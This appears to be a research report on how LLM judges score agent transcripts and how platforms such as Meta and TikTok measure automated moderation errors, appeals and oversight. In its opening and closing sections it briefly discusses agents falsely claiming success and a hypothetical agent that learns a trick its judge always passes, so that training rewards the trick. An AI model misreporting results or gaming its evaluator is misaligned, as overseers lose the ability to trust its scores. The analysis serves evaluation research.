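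Ma and colleagues told their judge to trust tool results and database records but not the agent's claims. They did not test the judge without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. A more direct experiment would add a false claim of success to failed runs, change nothing else, and count how many more the judge passed.

KC designed a similar test for tool calls. It takes a correct transcript and damages it in one of nine ways, such as changing a value the agent sends to a tool, swapping one tool's name for another's, or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Another version adds redundant steps to see whether a judge prefers longer runs. KC released the software but reported no results for any judge, so the best evidence on planted faults is still Mohammadi's experiment, in which the judge saw only the user's request and the final reply.

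### Favouring the same family of models

Developers often use a judge from the same company as one of the agents they are testing. Such a judge can pass a larger share of that agent's failures than of other agents' failures without being biased. On the phone runs, the baseline judge built on GPT-5-mini passed 37.5% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failures and only 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Judges built on other models also had more trouble spotting the GPT-5-mini agent's failures, perhaps because a stronger agent fails in less obvious ways.

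Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the gap that the other backbones showed, which left an excess of 11 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 21). When they pooled all six judging methods, the excess fell to 2.1 points and was compatible with zero. The Qwen judge was 8.8 points harsher on its own family's failures than expected from the other backbones' results.

Tests of whether newer judges favour agents from their own model family also give mixed results. When Jang and colleagues rescored runs by two GPT agents with a Gemini judge, the pass rate was on average 3 points higher than with the GPT judge. Ma and colleagues found no sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured Claude agents. But the Qwen 3.5 judge, a 2026 model, scored Qwen agents an average of 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, and other agents only 1.3 points higher.

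Most of the runs in this comparison have no human labels, so part of the difference could come from Gemini scoring Qwen agents too harshly. Favouritism also cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qwen judge gave Claude Opus 4.5 an extra 5 points. The overall ranking of agents barely changed between judges, but some of the gaps between agents did change. Qwen 3.5-27B led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.2 points with Sonnet as the judge, 2.7 points with Gemini, and 10.5 points with Qwen.

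## What platforms report about automated moderation

Researchers can test a moderation model only on posts they have collected and with prompts they have written, but platforms can check the decisions their own systems made. Several platforms publish error figures from these checks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published some of the most detailed figures and is openly replacing human reviewers with LLMs. TikTok reports how much of its moderation is fully automated and how often those automated decisions are right.

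### Meta's switch to LLMs

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move its content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), this AI is built on LLMs. Meta had long combined older software with human reviewers, many employed by contractors such as Accenture, and now plans to use fewer contractors.

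Meta wants the new systems to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People will still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most consequential decisions. Meta's examples of these decisions are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta does not list the initial decision to disable an account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has deleted accounts by mistake.

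According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff compare each model's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers and deploy the model only if it consistently does better than the current methods. If those reviewers' decisions count as the right answers, the test can show that a model agrees with them more often than ordinary reviewers and older software do, but not that it is more accurate than they are. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, but Meta does not say what they are.

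In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures cover only cases that would otherwise go to a person, not all of Meta's moderation decisions. Older software was already making many decisions without human review.

Outlets that summarised the story disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, a Chinese summary from June 25, 2026, puts it in 2026. The later date is more likely, because Meta said in December 2025 that it was still testing the LLMs and in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them.

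According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), insiders think Meta is shifting moderation from human reviewers to LLMs mainly to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the LLMs do the work better.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Meta's main evidence for its new moderation systems is a comparison with humans. In November 2026, replying to criticism from its own staff, the company said that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

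It does not give the human error rate, without which the first figure says little:

| Human error rate | LLM error rate, 13% lower | Mistakes avoided per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.74% | 26 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 130 |
| 30% | 26.1% | 390 |

An LLM with an error rate of 26.1% would be a poor moderator, and Meta's claim would still be true.

The claim about violations is slightly more informative. If the LLMs and the reviewers looked at the same posts, the LLMs could have found 10% more violations only if the reviewers found at most 91% of all violations. The reviewers could also have found far fewer. If they found half, for example, the LLMs found 55%.

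"Fewer mistakes" could also mean either a smaller number of wrongful removals or a lower rate. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break a rule and 100 do not. An LLM that finds 10% more violations removes 990 violating posts. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it also removes 87 permitted posts. But if the share of its removals that are wrong is 13% lower, at 8.7% instead of 10%, it removes about 94 permitted posts, only 6% fewer than the reviewers. If Meta uses the LLM to check more posts than people could, the number of wrongful removals could rise even though the rate has fallen.

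An average can also hide large differences between rules and languages. In the March announcement, Meta said its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes this area, the improvement elsewhere must be much smaller, and the LLMs may do worse than people in some areas.

Meta's other early results are harder still to interpret as error rates:

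- **Scams.** One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Meta does not say how many attempts it missed or how many harmless messages it flagged.
- **Impersonation.** User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. This does not cover people who are impersonated less often, or real accounts that the system mistook for fakes.
- **Fraudulent adverts.** Views of adverts with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% after a broader test.

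The system now in use may also differ from the one tested. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta did not say in its statement which model produced the 13% figure. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's recall fell sharply when OpenAI updated it, which is a reason to repeat such tests after every change of model.

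### How Meta estimates wrongful removals

Meta also publishes an absolute figure, the precision of its enforcement, and describes the method in *Precision* (2025). Staff sample posts that Meta has acted against, in several languages, and people label each one as violating or permitted. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company calculates the number of wrongful removals. For each type of violation, Meta multiplies the number of removals by the share that were wrong, then adds up the results. Separating the types matters because Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts on Facebook each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement.

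Suppose Meta removes 200 million posts as spam with 95% precision and 8 million for violence with 70% precision. Then 10 million of the spam removals and 2.4 million of the violence removals are wrong, or 12.4 million in total. Overall precision is 94%, even though 30% of the removals for violence are wrong. Raising precision for violence from 70% to 95% would raise the overall figure by only one point. A single precision figure for a whole platform is therefore a poor measure of precision for political speech, hate speech or anything else that makes up a small share of removals.

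If Meta has too few samples to measure precision for one category, it uses the figure for the next broader one. This hides an unusually high error rate in the smaller category if there is one.

Meta published its first precision figures in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Meta said that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were wrongly removed. The first figure is the relevant one for a person whose post was removed. The second is much lower because it covers all posts, and Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

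The only available count of wrongful removals for that quarter comes from a news aggregator. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives over 36.5 million on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, which together would be about 570,000 a day. These numbers are consistent with Meta's percentages, but an aggregator is a weak source.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug in the fourth quarter more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period", but that the rate of mistakes otherwise stayed about the same. It does not give the bug's duration or the number of posts affected. If wrongful removals doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%, so quarterly averages are a poor way to detect a sudden failure.

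By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). LLMs were replacing many human reviews by then, so these figures are some evidence against a general surge in wrongful removals. They don't show whether LLMs are more accurate than people, because Meta combines decisions by LLMs, older software and human reviewers in one figure, and any of them could have improved or got worse.

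Meta's figures are also much higher than the 31% to 55% precision that Majumdar and colleagues measured for LLMs on random Bluesky posts, but the two are not directly comparable. Spam makes up much of Meta's total, and Meta can raise precision by removing only the posts its systems rate as most likely to break its rules, though it then misses more violations.

Changes in labelling could explain part of Instagram's improvement. Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Reviewers then labelled samples differently, which raised the measured amount of nudity on Instagram. If the people who label removed posts also became more likely to call them violations, they would confirm more removals as correct, and measured precision would rise without any change in the removals themselves. Meta does not say whether the changes affected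 its precision samples.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since January, when the company began to allow more speech. Much of that fall may have come from Meta removing less, because a platform that removes half as many posts also makes half as many wrongful removals if the same share of its removals are wrong.

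### TikTok's figures

TikTok automates most of its enforcement in the European Union. According to company figures quoted by Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and its systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. TikTok said that 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct".

If the 93.8% applies to the 112 million removals, software made about 105 million of them. An error rate of 2.4% would then mean about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

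In the first half of 2026, the automated share rose slightly to 94.1% of about 104 million removals, according to a later Social Media Today article (2026). TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, 64 more than in the previous report but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. The article gives no new figure for the accuracy of automated decisions.

The 97.6% is lower than the 99.2% accuracy that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million pieces of content, but the two figures may not be comparable. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes that the later total includes comments for the first time. Short comments may be harder to judge than videos, and TikTok may also have changed how it calculates the figure. If both figures measure the same thing, the error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4% in half a year.

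TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate:

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Reinstated | Reinstated as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million (91%) | 8.95 million | 4.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87%) | 8.36 million | 4.8% |

TikTok reversed about 4.6% of its removals worldwide in the second half of 2025, based on figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is almost twice the 2.4% error rate TikTok gave for automated decisions in the EU. The worldwide figures include removals by people and leave out comments, so they don't prove the EU figure wrong. Reversals also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or challenged.

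The interpretation of TikTok's 97.6% figure therefore depends on what the company means by "confirmed." If reviewers checked a random sample of automated decisions, the figure is an estimate of precision. If TikTok instead counted every decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it, the true precision could be much lower.

### Recall in the EU reports

Meta's global figures do not show how many violations it misses, but EU law now requires large platforms to report recall for their automated systems as well. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new standard format, for the second half of 2025:

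| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reports accuracy that rounds to 100%, although its systems miss almost half of violations. YouTube's accuracy is 98.9%, but its recall, the share of violations it catches, is close to zero. Accuracy can be high despite these misses because most posts are permitted. YouTube's figures would be consistent with about 1% of items being violations and its software flagging almost none of them. YouTube reported adverts separately, with a recall of 99.96%.

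The companies seem to be measuring different things, so their figures don't show that X's software is far better than Facebook's. TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that its systems acted on without human review. TikTok therefore appears to be dividing the violations its software handled by all the violations it acted on. Violations that neither software nor people found would not count as missed. If TikTok acted on 100 million violations and overlooked another 50 million, this method would still give a recall of 93.8%, but the true recall would be about 63%.

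TikTok's accuracy figure supports this reading. Accuracy normally counts all the permitted posts that a system correctly leaves up, so it should be above 99% on a platform that removes fewer than 1% of uploads. Without those posts, TikTok's precision and recall give an accuracy of about 91.7%, almost exactly the figure TikTok reported.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%. This could be because the company averaged each measure across countries or types of content.

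YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is also hard to take literally. During the same six months, the company reported taking nearly 30 million actions in the EU on its own initiative under its terms of service. It attributed far more of these to automation in its report than in the records it sent to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. A system with recall that low would hardly produce such numbers, so YouTube probably defined recall in an unusual way.

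Facebook and Instagram's lower figures may be more accurate. To measure recall, a platform has to look for violations among the posts it left up, and a careful search usually finds many, which lowers measured recall. But the table does not show how each company searched.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU database and found that the companies often contradicted themselves about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it had acted almost instantly. TikTok was more consistent and marked 91% of its database records as fully automated.

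Errors by language are even harder to compare. Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country. National averages can hide a weakness in one language, because a user who writes in Hungarian in Romania, for example, would be counted with Romanian speakers.

None of these platforms reports LLMs separately from other automated tools. Most of Meta's figures for the second half of 2025 probably describe its older software, since it began to deploy the new systems widely only in 2026.

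### When AI also measures the results

Meta also looks for missed violations by estimating prevalence, which in its reports is the share of content views that land on violating posts, including those its systems never flagged. Prevalence differs from recall because it also depends on what people post. For example, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, and Meta attributed the increase to world events.

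Meta says in its latest report that it reduced the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook by using LLMs to find posts its other systems had missed. Prevalence fell by nearly 30%, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

However, Meta probably changed how it measured prevalence between those two dates. In March 2026, it said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall could therefore come from AI labelling borderline posts differently from people.

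A larger problem would arise if the AI that measures prevalence made the same mistakes as the AI that removes posts. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 views are of violating posts, and a new moderation model removes posts that account for 30 of those views, leaving 70. If the measuring model misses a fifth of those, it counts only 56. Meta would report a fall of 44% when the real fall was 30%, and the violations that both models missed would not appear in any statistic.

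Meta's human labels are not fully independent of its models either. According to The Decoder, Meta trained its moderation models on past decisions by its reviewers. If those reviewers regularly misread a dialect or a kind of joke, the models can learn the same mistake, and other reviewers with the same training may confirm it. Precision would then look high even though the models and reviewers had both misapplied the rule.

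One reason to automate the measurement is the amount of human labelling it requires. With a simple random sample, people would have to label over a million views to get a range as narrow as 0.07–0.08%. Platforms could reduce that work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, or by using prediction-powered inference, as long as the human labellers did not see the AI's verdicts. Meta says only that AI will "help" with the measurement, so it may already do something like this.

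Outsiders cannot currently check the results from public data. Eight large social media platforms sent the EU database about 630 million records of moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues explain that these records contain only metadata and can't be linked to particular posts. Researchers can therefore count the decisions but can't judge whether they were right. The database also doesn't record violations that platforms missed.

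The four chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, have called on Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also offered to assess the systems independently. In October 2026 the Board began research on how the whole industry should use LLMs for moderation, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

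The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes two other ways to check platforms' figures in the EU, yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and access to internal data for approved researchers. Checking precision this way would take few people. If an auditor could draw 1,000 removed posts at random and have outside experts label them, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. A sample of that size for each major language and type of violation would show whether most removals are wrong in some of these areas despite an overall precision of 91%. Measuring recall would take far more work because violations are rare among the posts that the platform left up.

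## What appeals, outside reviewers and staff reveal

Users contest millions of moderation decisions, and the outcomes show platforms' mistakes without relying on the companies' own accuracy tests. Outside bodies also review some decisions, and moderation staff have described what they see. Most of this evidence covers moderation as a whole and does not separate LLMs from older software or human reviewers.

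### Appeals inside platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal to a platform when it removes or restricts their content or account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

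That is a lot of reversals, but it does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. The overturn rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 600 (12%) | 600 (2%) |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 1,400 (1.5%) | 1,400 (2%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
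| Wrongful removals that stay in place | 4,400 | 29,400 |

Platforms A and B both overturn 30% of appealed decisions, although B makes six times as many mistakes. On A, people are much more likely to appeal when their posts broke no rule. Hardly anyone appeals on B, perhaps because the appeal form is hard to find.

The example assumes that the platforms decide every appeal correctly. If A handled appeals with software that repeated two-thirds of the original mistakes, only 200 of the 2,000 appeals would succeed. These worse appeal decisions would lower the overturn rate to 10% and make A look more accurate.

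Most people do not appeal. Large platforms recorded about 630 million decisions in the EU database for the second half of 2025 alone, nearly four times the number that users contested in two years.

Missed violations seldom reach an appeal, because someone who posts a scam has no reason to complain that it is still online. Someone else has to see it, report it, and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. If a platform's software flagged nothing, there would be no removals to appeal, so the overturn rate for removals could not reveal the problem.

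### Rulings by outside bodies

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit that started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and charges platforms a fee for each case. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to follow the rulings.

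Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* gives an overturn rate of 77%, but most of those rulings were defaults. The share of defaults was even higher in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, which overlaps with the first report by five months:

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Default decisions for the user | 52% | 72% |
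| Overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Overturned, as a share of reviewed cases | about 52% | 59% |

A default means the platform did not supply the content, so it does not show that the platform's decision was wrong. Counting defaults as overturned decisions would raise the second report's rate from 59% to 88%.

In the second period, the centre disagreed with 52% of the platform removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. Hate speech accounted for most of the second group. The centre reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and found that 1,006 (70%) broke the rules. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. The centre also overturned 35 of 77 decisions (45%) to remove posts as hate speech.

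The 70% figure depends heavily on who submitted the cases. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and media diversity supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up. These groups probably pick clear violations and know the rules well. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions that the Slovak group digiQ challenged and 64% of those from the Polish association Never Again. So a platform's overturn rate could change because a different group started sending cases, even if its moderation stayed the same.

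The cases still show that platforms left up about 1,000 reported posts that outside reviewers judged to be hate speech under the platforms' own policies. Most of digiQ's cases were in Slovak, and according to Appeals Centre Europe, the posts had either escaped automated filters or not been assessed at all. That is consistent with moderation models performing worse in some languages, but it does not show how often the filters miss Slovak hate speech overall.

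Some overturned decisions are disagreements about how to read a rule rather than clear mistakes. One Facebook post claimed that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta reviewed it and found no violation. Appeals Centre Europe recommended removal based on Meta's general principles and its stated reasons for the policy, but another reviewer might have sided with Meta.

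According to the European Commission, dispute settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a rate of 72.1% for cases that received a substantive legal review from User Rights, a body in Berlin. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in showing that outside review is useful.

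Platforms do not always change their decision after a successful dispute. According to User Rights, the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases from the three campaigning organisations in which platforms had followed its rulings.

### Account bans

Outside review has revealed least about account bans, where a mistake can make someone lose a business or years of photographs. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only material such as the user's profile text.

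The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, a lower rate than for removed posts. This figure may not apply to the thousands of suspensions it couldn't review. For example, platforms may have found it easier to supply content when an account had a clear recent violation, in which case 35% would be too low for the rest.

Drawing on a July 2026 *New York Times* investigation, Constantin describes one user's appeal to the platform itself. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her it would delete the accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

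Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. If the hackers posted such material, the software may have classified it correctly even though the wrong person lost her accounts. A more accurate judge of posts would not prevent that kind of mistake, because the evidence is in how someone gained access to the account. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and contacted Meta employees, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

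Scoop describes a 2025 case in New Zealand in which two women had waited weeks or months for help with their disabled accounts. Meta acted within hours of an enquiry from the broadcaster RNZ. A quick reversal after a journalist's call suggests that the ordinary appeal had failed, although a company might also restore an account just to avoid bad publicity.

Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. The cases are therefore evidence about automated enforcement and appeals at Meta, but not about the accuracy of its new LLMs. They also don't show how common wrongful bans are. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but some may have lost their accounts for good reason, and others may have signed in sympathy.

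It is also unclear how many appeals AI decides. Constantin says that an automated process rejected Hanson's appeal, and that Meta announced in March that AI would help handle appeals. But Meta also listed appeals against disabled accounts among the decisions it would leave to people. These accounts could both be true if AI rejects some appeals before a person sees them, but a user who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether a person reviewed the appeal.

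Meta's Oversight Board heard the same complaint in its first case about an account ban. Its charter does not let it take appeals from users who have lost their accounts, so Meta referred the case. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Many also believed that no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal.

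The Board did not test these claims, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. In the case itself, it agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. But it recommended that platforms tell users what part automation played in a decision, let them explain in writing why they are appealing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.

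Meta also missed a serious violation in that case. The user had posted two images of the journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either one promptly, and banned the account only after the journalist had complained twice through employees she knew. The Board noted that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

### Oversight Board cases about automation

Several earlier decisions by the Board turned on automated enforcement. All of them concern older software, but the mistakes could recur with LLMs.

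In one of its first rulings, in 2021, the Board considered an Instagram post about breast cancer by a woman in Brazil, which software had removed for nudity. Facebook had already restored the post, but the Board said the fully automated decision showed a "lack of proper human oversight", according to *Facebook oversight board first rulings coronavirus misinformation hate speech*. The same kind of error was still occurring in 2025, when Appeals Centre Europe overturned Facebook's removal of an image of someone checking himself for testicular cancer, which Meta's rules allow. It is not known whether software or a person made the later decision.

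In another case, automation multiplied a human mistake. Meta keeps banks of banned images, and its software removes new copies of any image in them. Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about the Colombian police to one of these banks. *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* reports that 215 people appealed against the removal of their copies, and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the Board accepted the case.

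The Board suggested that successful appeals should trigger a review of the bank itself. LLM judges need a similar safeguard. If a platform puts a mistaken past decision into a judge's prompt as an example, the judge may repeat the mistake on many similar posts, and correcting those decisions one by one would not remove the example from the prompt.

In a 2023 case, Meta's software removed an Instagram video and then rejected the user's appeal, and no person reviewed either decision, according to *Meta oversight board removed videos israel hamas conflict* (2023). The video showed killed and injured Palestinians, including children, after an apparent strike near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Users can usually only suspect that no person reviewed a decision, but the Board could establish it because it can ask Meta how it made the decision.

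The Oversight Board has also found violations that Meta missed. In *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, a user had reported a Facebook image whose caption said that Jewish people enable every "evil force" and blackmail politicians. Meta left the post up and removed it only when the Board asked about it. The overall miss rate can't be inferred from one such case, but the Board reports two facts relevant to it. Meta now relies more on user reports, and less on its own searches, to find hateful posts and many other violations. It also has not yet given the Board the accuracy figures the Board had asked it to publish, which would allow comparison between languages.

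### What Meta and TikTok staff say

Meta employees have criticised the move to LLMs in two sets of interviews. In June 2026, one insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, as The Decoder reports. According to heise, critics inside the company also said it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected this.

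In November, employees gave *The Guardian* a similar account. According to Harrison Dupré, they complained that the AI handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts it should have left up. They also said that mistakes had become harder to correct. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. Another said that even users who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching a person who could help.

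Meta replied that its new systems made fewer mistakes than people on average and that users could appeal. It also denied that politics influenced its enforcement.

Retellings of the *Guardian* story differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were down to two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports teams shrinking by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 15 to 20 people left in the first account and 10 to 15 in the second.

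Unnamed employees are good witnesses to things they see directly, such as a disbanded team or a missing performance measure. They are less reliable on how often the AI errs, because staff who handle complaints mainly see decisions that went wrong. Some may also fear for their jobs. Other outlets repeated the stories, but this adds little evidence because each story rests on one newspaper's interviews. Still, two newspapers, five months apart, heard about wrongful removals and weak oversight, which makes an isolated grievance less likely.

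The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose human reviewers err on 10% of decisions in every language, while an LLM errs on 8% in the languages that account for 90% of decisions and on 15% in the rest. The LLM's average error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate and matches the improvement Meta claims. But users of the remaining languages would face 50% more errors than before. Settling the question would require error rates for each language.

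Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase seems to support the employees, but it could also come from more people learning about the group and reporting their cases. The count does not show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator who worked there for three years, told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that moderators protect the public from what the software misses. She said they dealt with material including pornography, terrorist content, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

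TikTok points out that it removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. This figure is compatible with Ouazar's account. The remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, and they may include some of the hardest to recognise. The automated share would also rise if TikTok employed fewer moderators and they found fewer violations, even if the software had not improved.

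## Where transcript scoring is used and what its users have found

Developers and companies use transcript judges to grade benchmark runs, reward agents in training, search for cheating and faulty tasks, monitor their own agents, and score customer service. They publish much more about the judges' errors in some of these uses than in others. When a judge wrongly passes an agent's run, the error usually comes to light only if someone rereads the transcript, because nobody appeals it the way people can appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts.

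### Grading benchmark runs and real work

Some benchmarks grade runs without an LLM. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods, including comparing the agent's answer with a stored one and running tests on its code. With any grader, wrongly passing a run makes the agent look more capable than it is, and companies decide what to release and deploy partly on the basis of these scores. The benchmark's makers usually check the grader. In the three studies of about 100 runs described earlier, the judges they chose agreed with people on 86% to 97% of runs.

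Programs also make grading mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark from the AI evaluation group METR, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. People therefore still need to read some transcripts when a program replaces an LLM judge.

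In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the everyday tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI gives no error rate for the classifier, and its charts leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

Leaving out the uncertain sessions could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose that 50 of 100 sessions are clear successes, 20 are clear failures and 30 are uncertain. The chart would show a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. OpenAI offers the figures as evidence of how far AI is speeding up its research, so passing sessions that actually failed would exaggerate the speedup. The researchers who set the tasks could check a random sample of the verdicts, since they should know whether the work was good.

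### Rewards in training

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to select synthetic training data, as You and colleagues describe. Wrongly passing a transcript does more damage here, because the agent learns to repeat the behavior that passed. In the training experiment with phone agents, more accurate rewards produced more successful agents.

Even a judge with a very low error rate can cause problems in training if its errors are predictable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks. The judge correctly scores 50 successes and 940 failures, but in the other 10 attempts the agent uses a trick that the judge always passes. The judge is 99% accurate, but one reward in six goes to the trick, so training will make the trick more common. Once the agent uses it in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the same judge is at most 70% accurate. Accuracy measured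 before training can therefore be far too optimistic.

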